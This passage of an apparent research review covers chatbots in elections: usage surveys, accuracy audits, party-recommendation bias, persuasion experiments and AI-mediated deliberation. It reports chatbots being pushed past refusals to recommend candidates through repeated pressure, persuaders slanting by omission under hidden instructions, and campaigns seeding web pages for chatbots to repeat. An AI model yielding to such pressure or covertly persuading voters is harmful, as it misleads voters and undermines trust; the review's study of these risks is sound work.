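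None of these trials tested the leading models of 2026, and where researchers name the model, it dates from 2024. Newer models could raise open-book scores, since BallotBot users still got 10.6% of the in-depth questions wrong, but they would not necessarily help people remember more. The Stanford team plans to compare VoteMate, a nonpartisan AI voting assistant, with leading general models on accuracy and neutrality, and to test whether voters learn from it.

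The tested systems were also more carefully built than many that voters use. Yamil Velez, who worked on the chatbot with Sevi, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally rely on a curated and verified database, but that existing ones pull information from across the internet. So the good results for BallotBot and the Ballotpedia guide may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

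### Whether forgetting matters

Californians can fill in their ballots at home with a chatbot open, so they may not need to memorise every measure, just as lawyers don't memorise every statute. Finding the right answer while voting may be enough for judging a proposal in advance.

But this works only if people go back to the tool. BallotBot remained available after the first survey, and the researchers sent a reminder with a link, but only about 14% of users opened it again in the following week. The figure for the guide was 13%. More people might have returned just before voting.

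Voters also need some knowledge to ask a good question. The tenant in Los Angeles who blames her council for not controlling her rent could ask a chatbot which government is responsible, but she may never think to if she has forgotten that Costa-Hawkins exists. Memory also helps people notice errors. Someone who remembers that the Legislative Analyst expected some rents to rise has a reason to doubt an explainer that mentions only the rents that would fall. Remembering therefore matters more for judging results and checking the explainer than for deciding how to vote on a measure at hand.

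Researchers could separate these uses by letting a random half of participants keep the chatbot during the delayed test and recording who consults it. A longer trial is practical. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 4,423 American voters. Researchers paid most of them a few dollars a week to talk to a chatbot, and 81% completed the final survey. The same approach could test what people learn and remember over a whole campaign.

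### Misleading explanations and bad policies

In most of the factual tests in these trials, an answer counted as correct if it matched the source material. This is a reasonable way to measure comprehension, but to oversee policy, citizens must also notice when an explanation is misleading or a policy is bad, and none of the trials directly measured whether they could. A voter could answer every question in the BallotBot trial correctly and still miss a clause that defeats the ballot measure's purpose.

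The second trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closest, because some participants used a chatbot instructed to take a side. On average, the chatbot did not make them believe more false statements. But the researchers did not count how many participants noticed the slant, and a list of true and false claims is poorly suited to detecting slant that works by omission.

A direct test could use two versions of an invented rent-control measure with the same title and stated aim. One version would exempt nearly all the homes it is supposed to cover. Researchers would randomly assign each voter one version, along with an AI explainer, an official-style guide or only a campaign leaflet. If the explainer strengthened oversight, its users would support the defective version much less than the sound one, and this gap would be wider than among the other voters. Researchers could then repeat the test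 with an explainer that mentions the exemption only if someone asks.

No trial in this section tested whether an explainer helps voters judge a policy's results or hold the right official responsible. For rent control, researchers could give people data from cities that have tried it and see whether a chatbot helps them separate the law's effects from those of a housing shortage. Such a trial would be harder to run on the frontier AI bills, partly because they have no official voter guide for a chatbot to draw on.

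## How voters use chatbots, and how accurate and impartial the answers are

In most of the trials, researchers chose the participants, the chatbot and the subject. Outside a trial, voters may not ask a chatbot about politics, and those who do may get worse answers than BallotBot gave.

### How many voters ask

Few Americans seem to have consulted a chatbot about the 2026 midterm elections. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half of adults use them for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

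According to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of the people in that 8% had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, had wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These shares come from only 427 people, so they could easily be off by five points. Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information.

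A British survey found more use two years earlier. Luettgau and colleagues questioned 2,499 people in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Before the vote, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. But only 9% picked chatbots when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% who picked television. The 13% comes from a question about what people used chatbots for, and may include people who asked only about a foreign war.

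American polls from 2026 vary even more. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that in April, 56% of adults never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. The National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Pew asked a narrower question, about what people were doing at the time for one election. It also polled people two weeks or more before election day, so it missed anyone who turned to a chatbot only in the final days.

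Pew's 8% probably also leaves out many people who read AI explanations without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches Google for a ballot measure and reads the AI summary has used an AI explainer, but she could truthfully tell Pew that she hadn't used a chatbot.

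### What the conversations contain

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million real chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025, so its findings do not depend on people's memory, as survey results do. It found political content in 3.9% of the conversations, using a broad definition that covered elections and policy as well as asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency.

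Most of the political requests were for information, help with writing or help with a document, and far fewer stated an opinion. That changed somewhat among American users after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. They expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme positions, while users elsewhere did not. The election result had little effect on how often Americans brought up politics.

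The 3.9% is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared with Pew's 8%, which is a share of people. A voter who has 200 conversations a year with a chatbot, one of them about her ballot, counts fully in a survey, but that conversation is only 0.5% of her total. This also helps explain why Anthropic found that requests for advice on how to vote made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in a sample from late September 2026. If the total number of conversations is large enough, 0.01% of them can still involve many voters.

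Each source also misses different people. Pew's panel is designed to represent all American adults, but after refusals and dropouts at every stage, only 3% of the people originally approached answered. The British researchers recruited their sample online, so it leaves out people who rarely use the internet. Zu's conversations come from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share their data, a website for comparing models, and links that people made public. These collections would not include someone who used a private account to ask about her immigration status or her vote.

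### Mistakes about how to vote

Users have mixed impressions of how accurate the answers are. In the British survey, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. But users miss mistakes they can't recognise, so audits are a better guide to accuracy.

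Chatbots' answers about voting procedure are the easiest to check, because officials publish the correct answers. *AI and Elections*, by the nonpartisan American organisation States United, describes two rounds of tests covering 899 answers. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found none.

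This improvement is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. The first round asked three questions in six states, and the second asked a longer list in three states. During the second round, Google also replaced many of its written answers with bare lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. All 79 answers collected through one test account took this form. The ChatGPT result does not have this problem, though the researchers used the free version and did not say which model it ran on.

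Correct answers were often incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers.

Later tests, with more places and harder questions, found more mistakes. The largest, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of an NPR story, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

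Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected some answers through a connection meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar.

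The Washington Post set a harder task, asking six chatbots for a complete voter guide for an address in every county in the United States. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. 48% did not give the address's congressional district, and 22% of the rest gave the wrong one, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district and only about 41% named the right one. ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

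The language of the question also affects accuracy. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models about voting in ten states, in English and in Spanish. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is unusual in naming the exact versions tested, which were the defaults for ordinary users: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. All six did worse in Spanish. Accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.5 and by more than 20% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark. Four of the six failed to give an accurate and complete answer to more than 40% of the Spanish questions.

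### Mistakes about the news

Answers about current events are harder to grade, because the facts change and reasonable people disagree about what a fair answer should include. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study with the BBC in which journalists from 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which was serious in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The journalists used the free versions available in May and June 2025, so the results may not apply to current versions.

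Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is hard to interpret because an otherwise good answer could apparently fail for citing one poor source.

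| Test | When | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | How to register and when elections are | 7–8% of answers had a factual error |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | A longer list of questions about voting | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers |
| IFPG, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated |
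| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | A full voter guide for one address | About 11% of guides named the wrong district |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | News questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
| European Broadcasting Union | May–June 2025 | News questions | 20% of answers had major accuracy problems |

The table suggests that errors become more common as questions move away from simple facts on official websites. The tasks differ too much to show whether chatbots are getting better or worse over time.

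Chatbots did much better when researchers tested them with false claims. In ISD's test, no model affirmed a misleading claim in English more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. These results are encouraging for people who use a chatbot to check what they have heard, as most of Pew's election users did. But well-known falsehoods are easier to check because fact-checkers have already written about them, which may not be true of a new claim about a local candidate.

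The audits leave out much of what matters for popular oversight. Most tested chatbots on when, where and how to vote, but in Pew's survey nearly twice as many people had looked for candidates' positions as for that kind of information. None tested whether a chatbot correctly explains what a measure such as Proposition 33 would change, or how the frontier AI bills differ. An auditor could test this by having lawyers on both sides agree on what an accurate explanation must include, then asking each chatbot in ordinary voters' words.

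### Where the answers come from

Links are a voter's main way of checking a chatbot's answer. In States United's second round, 41.5% of the links led to state or local government websites and 12.3% to Wikipedia, which ChatGPT relied on heavily for questions about candidates. For those questions, chatbots almost never linked to the official list of who had filed to run.

Some of the pages that chatbots cite are AI-generated. Schaul and Duncan traced one of ChatGPT's errors to a small website that had put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and corrected the page. If several chatbots draw on the same faulty site, they will make the same mistake, and a voter who compares two of them will be falsely reassured.

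IFPG found that chatbots tended to use less trustworthy websites when researchers repeated opponents' criticisms of a candidate. In the Forum AI study, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The same study found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden errors, so judging answers by their citations would mislead voters.

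### Advice on which party to choose

A fully accurate answer can still favour one side. This is easier to measure when chatbots recommend how to vote, because researchers can compare their recommendations with those of a voting advice application.

The Dutch data protection authority tested the voting advice of four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It created imaginary voters whose views each matched a particular party's, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat which party each voter should choose. The first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. The chatbots hardly ever recommended some other parties, even to voters whose answers matched those parties' positions exactly. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

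Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used real voters instead. They took 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and stated their views on taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy. They gave those views to Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, and had it choose a party for each person. They then scored how well each party matched the voter with the formula

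−Σ *w* × |*x* − *z*|

where *x* is the voter's position on an issue from 1 to 11, *z* is the party's position according to political scientists, *w* is how important the voter considers the issue, from 1 to 5, and Σ adds up the three issues. A perfect match scores zero. If a voter stands at 9 on immigration and gives it an importance of 5, a party at 7 loses ten points on that issue and a party at 10 loses only five.

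For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a better-matching party than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for about a third and a worse match for about 12%. The gains were largest among people with little education or little interest in politics, who are the least likely to use an ordinary voting advice application. The result is promising, but the comparison favours Gemini because real voters also cared about pensions, leaders and possible coalitions, which were not part of the score.

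A fairer comparison is with a simple program that always picks the party with the best score. Gemini chose the same party as the program 68% of the time. When it chose a different party, that party was usually on the correct side of politics.

| Party | Actual vote in the sample | Simple program's choice | Gemini's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Die Linke (far left) | Not given | 5% | 2% |

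Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the program had matched with the centre-right parties. The Dutch authority found a similar pattern, with one party on each side of the political spectrum being recommended to voters who matched neighbouring parties. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that parties with more media coverage may appear more often in a model's training data. They could not test this, and Gemini may instead have placed the parties differently from the experts.

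Small distortions can matter in a close election. If 3% of German voters had followed Gemini's advice instead of the simple program's, the AfD would have gained about 0.3 percentage points. In that election the BSW, a new party that Gemini also hardly ever recommended, fell about 0.02 points short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament.

The German study used one model and three issues. By September 2026, ISD had tested a newer version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only on voting procedure. Real users also seldom describe their views as numbers, and a chatbot may draw on their earlier conversations. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is studying how answers vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

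### Refusals and other changes for 2026

Developers have mostly tried to avoid the problem by making their chatbots decline to recommend anyone. OpenAI announced such a rule for ChatGPT before the 2024 presidential election. A study reported in Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) found that chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

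The refusals are easy to get round. McQue (2026) tested five chatbots on elections in New York for the NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. All five declined at first. But after two or three messages, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI produced lists of candidates for an imaginary liberal voter and an imaginary conservative one. Gemini did not, and no chatbot gave a list to an independent voter worried about the cost of living.

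OpenAI objected that this deliberate pressure was not typical of how voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic argued that Claude's lists only applied the criteria in the user's own messages. This distinction is reasonable, because a voter who opposes gun controls and asks which candidates agree with her is using the chatbot as a voting advice application and still making the political judgement herself. But the list needs to be correct and complete, and the other tests give reason to doubt that it would be. Refusing to answer also has a drawback, because it withholds help from the uninterested voters who gained most in the German study.

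Several companies made further changes for the midterms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published election policies, while Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not. OpenAI and Anthropic partnered with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. Claude and ChatGPT now show a separate link to a trusted site below their answers to many election questions. Anthropic also updated Claude's standing instructions on voting advice. Amazon stopped its assistant, Alexa, from making voter guides after The Washington Post contacted the company about its tests.

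A link outside the answer is a sensible precaution because it doesn't depend on the model being right. Jevin West, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that these links were a step in the right direction, though he thought warnings that an answer may be wrong did only limited good. The Post found frequent errors despite the partnerships. Nobody in these tests asked the same questions before and after a company made changes, so it is hard to know which changes helped.

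Google's switch to lists of links shows how suddenly a developer can change what voters see. States United found that Google's written answers had mentioned a state election website 56% of the time, while the lists never did, though many of them linked to government pages. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its answer mentioned accuracy and making money from search. Language models can't reliably explain their developers' decisions, so this answer is poor evidence of Google's reasons, though States United treats it as an admission by the company.

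### Chatbots instructed to persuade

The systems in these audits were meant to inform people. Anyone with access to a language model can also instruct it to change people's minds, and several large experiments have measured how well this works.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its three experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

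Talking with GPT-4o moved people's views about 3 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, making conversation 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. More than a third of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Conversation had no such advantage in the learning trials, where a chatbot generally taught people no more than a well-designed page. This may be because a persuader can answer each objection as it comes up, whereas a quiz only requires people to find a fact.

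Tailoring the message to each person's character, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average. Facts mattered much more. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and the number of checkable claims explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between versions.

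The extra claims were less reliable. In one comparison, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. A system that combined the most effective methods moved people's views by about 16 points, and around 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Another AI system did most of the fact-checking, so these percentages are approximate, but the pattern held across models and methods.

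Hause Lin and colleagues tested the same thing in real elections, in a Nature study published in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters around 10 points. When the researchers stopped the Polish chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for their opponents.

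Earlier studies measured changes in people's ratings on a scale, which may not reflect changes in what they do. Trials published in 2026 therefore asked people to sign real petitions, and a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by about 20 percentage points. But success at changing opinions did not predict success at changing behaviour, so the earlier studies may be a poor guide to votes. The petition results may be a poor guide too, because signing a petition on the same screen is much easier than going out to vote weeks later.

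The best evidence against a large effect is the eight-week field experiment with American voters, in which covert persuasion by a chatbot had little effect on political views. In the large laboratory studies, people spent several minutes on a single subject the researchers had chosen, whereas over two months of ordinary life people also hear from friends, opponents and the news. A persuasive chatbot can therefore probably shift people's views during a conversation, but it is much less certain that it could change the result of an election in which both sides are campaigning.

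The purpose of the conversation may also affect how much a chatbot changes people's opinions. Luettgau and colleagues had participants use GPT-4o to research factual statements on assigned topics. Participants' political opinions changed no more when the model was told to argue for one side than when they used the ordinary version. Hackenburg's participants, by contrast, were discussing a political issue with the chatbot. If this explains the difference in results, voters who use a chatbot to look up facts are somewhat protected from being persuaded by it.

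### Telling an explainer from a persuader

A chatbot that informs and one that persuades can use the same model. They may differ only in a few lines of instructions, which the company or campaign running the chatbot writes and the user never sees. Developers can also train a model to persuade, which worked even better than instructions in Hackenburg's study.

Suppose a voter asks about Proposition 33. A chatbot designed to serve landlords' interests could mention the Legislative Analyst's forecasts of fewer homes to rent, higher rents for some tenants and lost tax revenue, but omit that other tenants would pay less. She could check every sentence against the official guide and find nothing false. She wouldn't notice the slant unless she already knew the missing information, which is what she was asking the chatbot for.

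A voter also cannot judge an answer by its style, because the qualities that make chatbots persuasive are ones anyone would want in an explainer. David Rand, one of the researchers on the Nature study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots persuade because they produce factual claims and explain things clearly. Before voting in a school board election, Rand himself uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates suited him best. Supplying the source limits what a chatbot can invent and gives the user something to check, though the answer can still be selective in what it emphasises.

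Voters can protect themselves a little from slanted answers by asking for the best case on each side, or by putting the same question to chatbots from different companies. An auditor can do more by asking for arguments for and against hundreds of measures and counting what each answer leaves out. A law could also require anyone who runs a political chatbot to publish the instructions it is given, although these would not reveal a slant that came from training.

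Researchers and AI companies already expect campaigns to run their own chatbots for voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If these carry the candidate's name, voters will at least know whose interests they serve. Bot Mutiny describes a less visible method, in which campaigns and influence operations write web pages so that ordinary chatbots will repeat them. A voter may then get a campaign's argument from a chatbot that nobody instructed to persuade her.

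## Experiments with AI that mediates group deliberation

An AI explainer works with one voter at a time, whereas an AI mediator drafts statements for a whole group. The best-tested mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

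### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine consists of two language models, both based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. One drafts statements and the other predicts how much each participant would like them. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
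3. The second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
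7. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements. Participants rank these, then choose between the best revision and the original.

Suppose a tenant, a landlord and a builder discuss rent control, and the first model drafts only three statements. The second model scores each statement for each person, and the scores determine the rankings.

| Draft statement | Tenant | Landlord | Builder |
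|---|---|---|---|
| A: Cities should be free to control all rents | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| B: Cities should control rents only in older buildings, and allow more construction | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| C: The state should keep its limits on local rent control | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Each statement is somebody's first choice, so an ordinary vote would end in a three-way tie. The machine instead compares the statements in pairs. The landlord and the builder prefer B to A, and the tenant and the builder prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons two to one. If no statement beats all the others, the voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares chains of such victories. The rule also prevents several near-copies of one statement from splitting its vote. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if the landlord disliked A even more.

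The landlord might then object that B ignores the cost of repairs, and a revised statement could let controlled rents rise with that cost.

The example also shows that one wrong prediction can change the winner. If the second model had wrongly predicted that the builder liked C best and B second, C would have beaten both rivals by two to one. The group might then never have seen the statement that most members preferred to each alternative. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

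### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, which helped it, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length.

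Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The AI did modestly better than amateur mediators, and professional mediators might have done better. Its developers consider its speed more important, since it takes seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

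Critiques improved the result. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. To check whether they did so just because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran a further test with 50 groups, in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Participants ranked those statements lower.

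### Changes in opinion

The researchers also measured how divided each group was before and after. Their index is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. Across the three main sets of groups, the index rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in every fifth group joining the majority. In the first set, the share of groups in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%.

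Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their index did not change, so seeing other people's opinions does not by itself explain the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The benefit may therefore come from having a good group statement to react to, whether a person or a machine writes it.

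Minorities influenced the group statements more than they influenced people's opinions. The researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, and that view had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. People still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of divided rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

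The weights are some evidence that the statements were balanced, but they measure only where a statement falls between two positions. A statement could fall in the right place and still omit the minority's best reason. Outside judges could have checked for this by listing each person's reasons and counting how many appeared in the final text.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, the researchers ran what they call a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for real assemblies, chose 200 people who together matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and used the machine to discuss nine questions.

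| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could be due to chance.

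Tessler and colleagues conclude that slant in the machine's statements did not cause these shifts, because groups that saw more statements on one side did not move significantly further towards that side. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated link was positive and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The event also lacked much of what makes an assembly useful for complex policy. Members heard no experts, received no briefing and did no fact-finding. They discussed broad questions that most people already have opinions about, and did not have to choose between detailed laws.

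### Approval and understanding

None of these experiments tested whether people understood a policy better afterwards. The researchers measured how strongly participants endorsed the statements, how they rated the quality of the arguments and which side they took on each question. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about the issue, but the Dutch voters who felt better informed after using a chatbot knew no more than the others.

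People can strongly approve of a group statement without any understanding of the policy. If five Californians all believed that Proposition 33 would have capped every rent in the state at once, the machine could write a clear statement of their shared view, and all five would probably endorse it. The machine cannot check facts, and its developers accept that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

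The machine might do more for inclusive equality, because a statement that includes opposing views could give people a more accurate idea of what others believe. Researchers could measure this by asking participants to guess, before and after, how other members of their group would answer.

### Citizens who never speak to each other

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design reflects a very narrow idea of democratic deliberation. On this view, the design overvalues agreement, keeps each participant in a private space, and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions.

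In an ordinary discussion, a landlord who says that rent control stops construction may have to answer a tenant who asks for evidence. The Habermas Machine gives the tenant no chance to ask him. If he changes his mind, it may be because the software found wording he could accept, and he may never have heard a direct reply to his argument.

Even the name is contentious. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe objects that Habermas did not want deliberation aimed at consensus. The paper concludes from such criticisms that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

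A more political objection to minipublics in general is that people take part as individuals, without a party, union or movement that could later press the government to act on the result. Speeding up mediation with AI would not give them that backing.

In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues defend keeping the process private, arguing that people may be more honest if they don't have to face those who disagree with them. The method copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side separately. They concede that this loses some of the trust and empathy people build in person, and say it is an open question whether agreements last without that trust and empathy. They also reply that a group statement need not hide disagreement, because it can record where members differ as well as what they agree on, and it is only a proposal that members are free to reject.

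They argue mainly that the process could work for large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the text at every level, which is easier than checking a single statement drawn from a thousand opinions.

So far the developers have tested the machine only on groups of up to five. They recognise that statements for large groups might be bland or include opinions that nobody expressed, and that people might misstate their views to influence the result. Combining statements in stages could also lose uncommon concerns. If 30 residents out of 1,000 worry about the same flood risk, but each is in a different small group, every group may drop the concern because only one member raised it.

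The experiments address only part of the critics' case. They show that a mediated statement brings people closer together than reading each other's opinions does. But no group discussed a question freely, so the experiments cannot show whether people reason better with the machine than in conversation. Researchers could settle this by giving every group the same briefing, having half the groups talk with a trained moderator and the other half use the machine, and then testing what members know and whether they can explain their opponents' reasons.

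### AI in live conversations

Other researchers have used AI to help people who do talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Before that person sent a message, the assistant suggested rephrasings that were more polite or showed more understanding of the other person's view. The writer could accept, edit or ignore them. According to The Decoder's *chatbots can improve online political debate*, the researchers recruited 1,574 people, and participants accepted two-thirds of the suggestions.

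People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views. This is useful evidence for inclusive equality, because people became more tolerant without anyone changing their position on policy. But the assistant had supplied some of the courtesy that the partners responded to, so each pair might get on less well without it.

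Results are less encouraging for AI that facilitates group discussion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided by text chat how to divide real donations between charities. The first study compared three frontier models as facilitators, and the second compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitation.

AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus in either study, yet participants consistently preferred having it, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive. But neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. The AI facilitators also measurably steered the groups.

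These results are particularly relevant because the models were recent and the decisions allocated real money. They do not contradict the findings on the Habermas Machine, since dividing a donation is a different task from writing a shared statement. But they show that participants' approval is a poor guide to whether a facilitator is fair. Anyone who uses an AI facilitator in a real assembly should therefore count how often each member speaks and compare the group's decisions with those of groups that have no facilitator.

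### A shared briefing before the chatbot

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not get the briefing that assemblies and Deliberative Polls usually provide. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people, most of them in the UK, a shared briefing before they talked to chatbots.

Participants imagined living in a city that planned to redesign a street. The plan, adapted from a real one in Lausanne, Switzerland, would replace parking spaces with bike lanes, benches and trees. Half read a web page with pictures. The other half received the same facts in narrated 360-degree videos that simulated a walk down the street and linked each fact to something visible there. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered and talked to two chatbots. "Flo" answered factual questions, and "Gustavo" encouraged people to reflect on trade-offs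 and other points of view.

The video group wrote more in the memory test (22 words on average, compared with 16) and recalled more figures correctly. In later conversations with Gustavo, 63% of the video group described a benefit and named who would receive it, compared with 44% of the readers. Readers seemed to ask Flo more about matters outside the briefing, though that difference could be due to chance.

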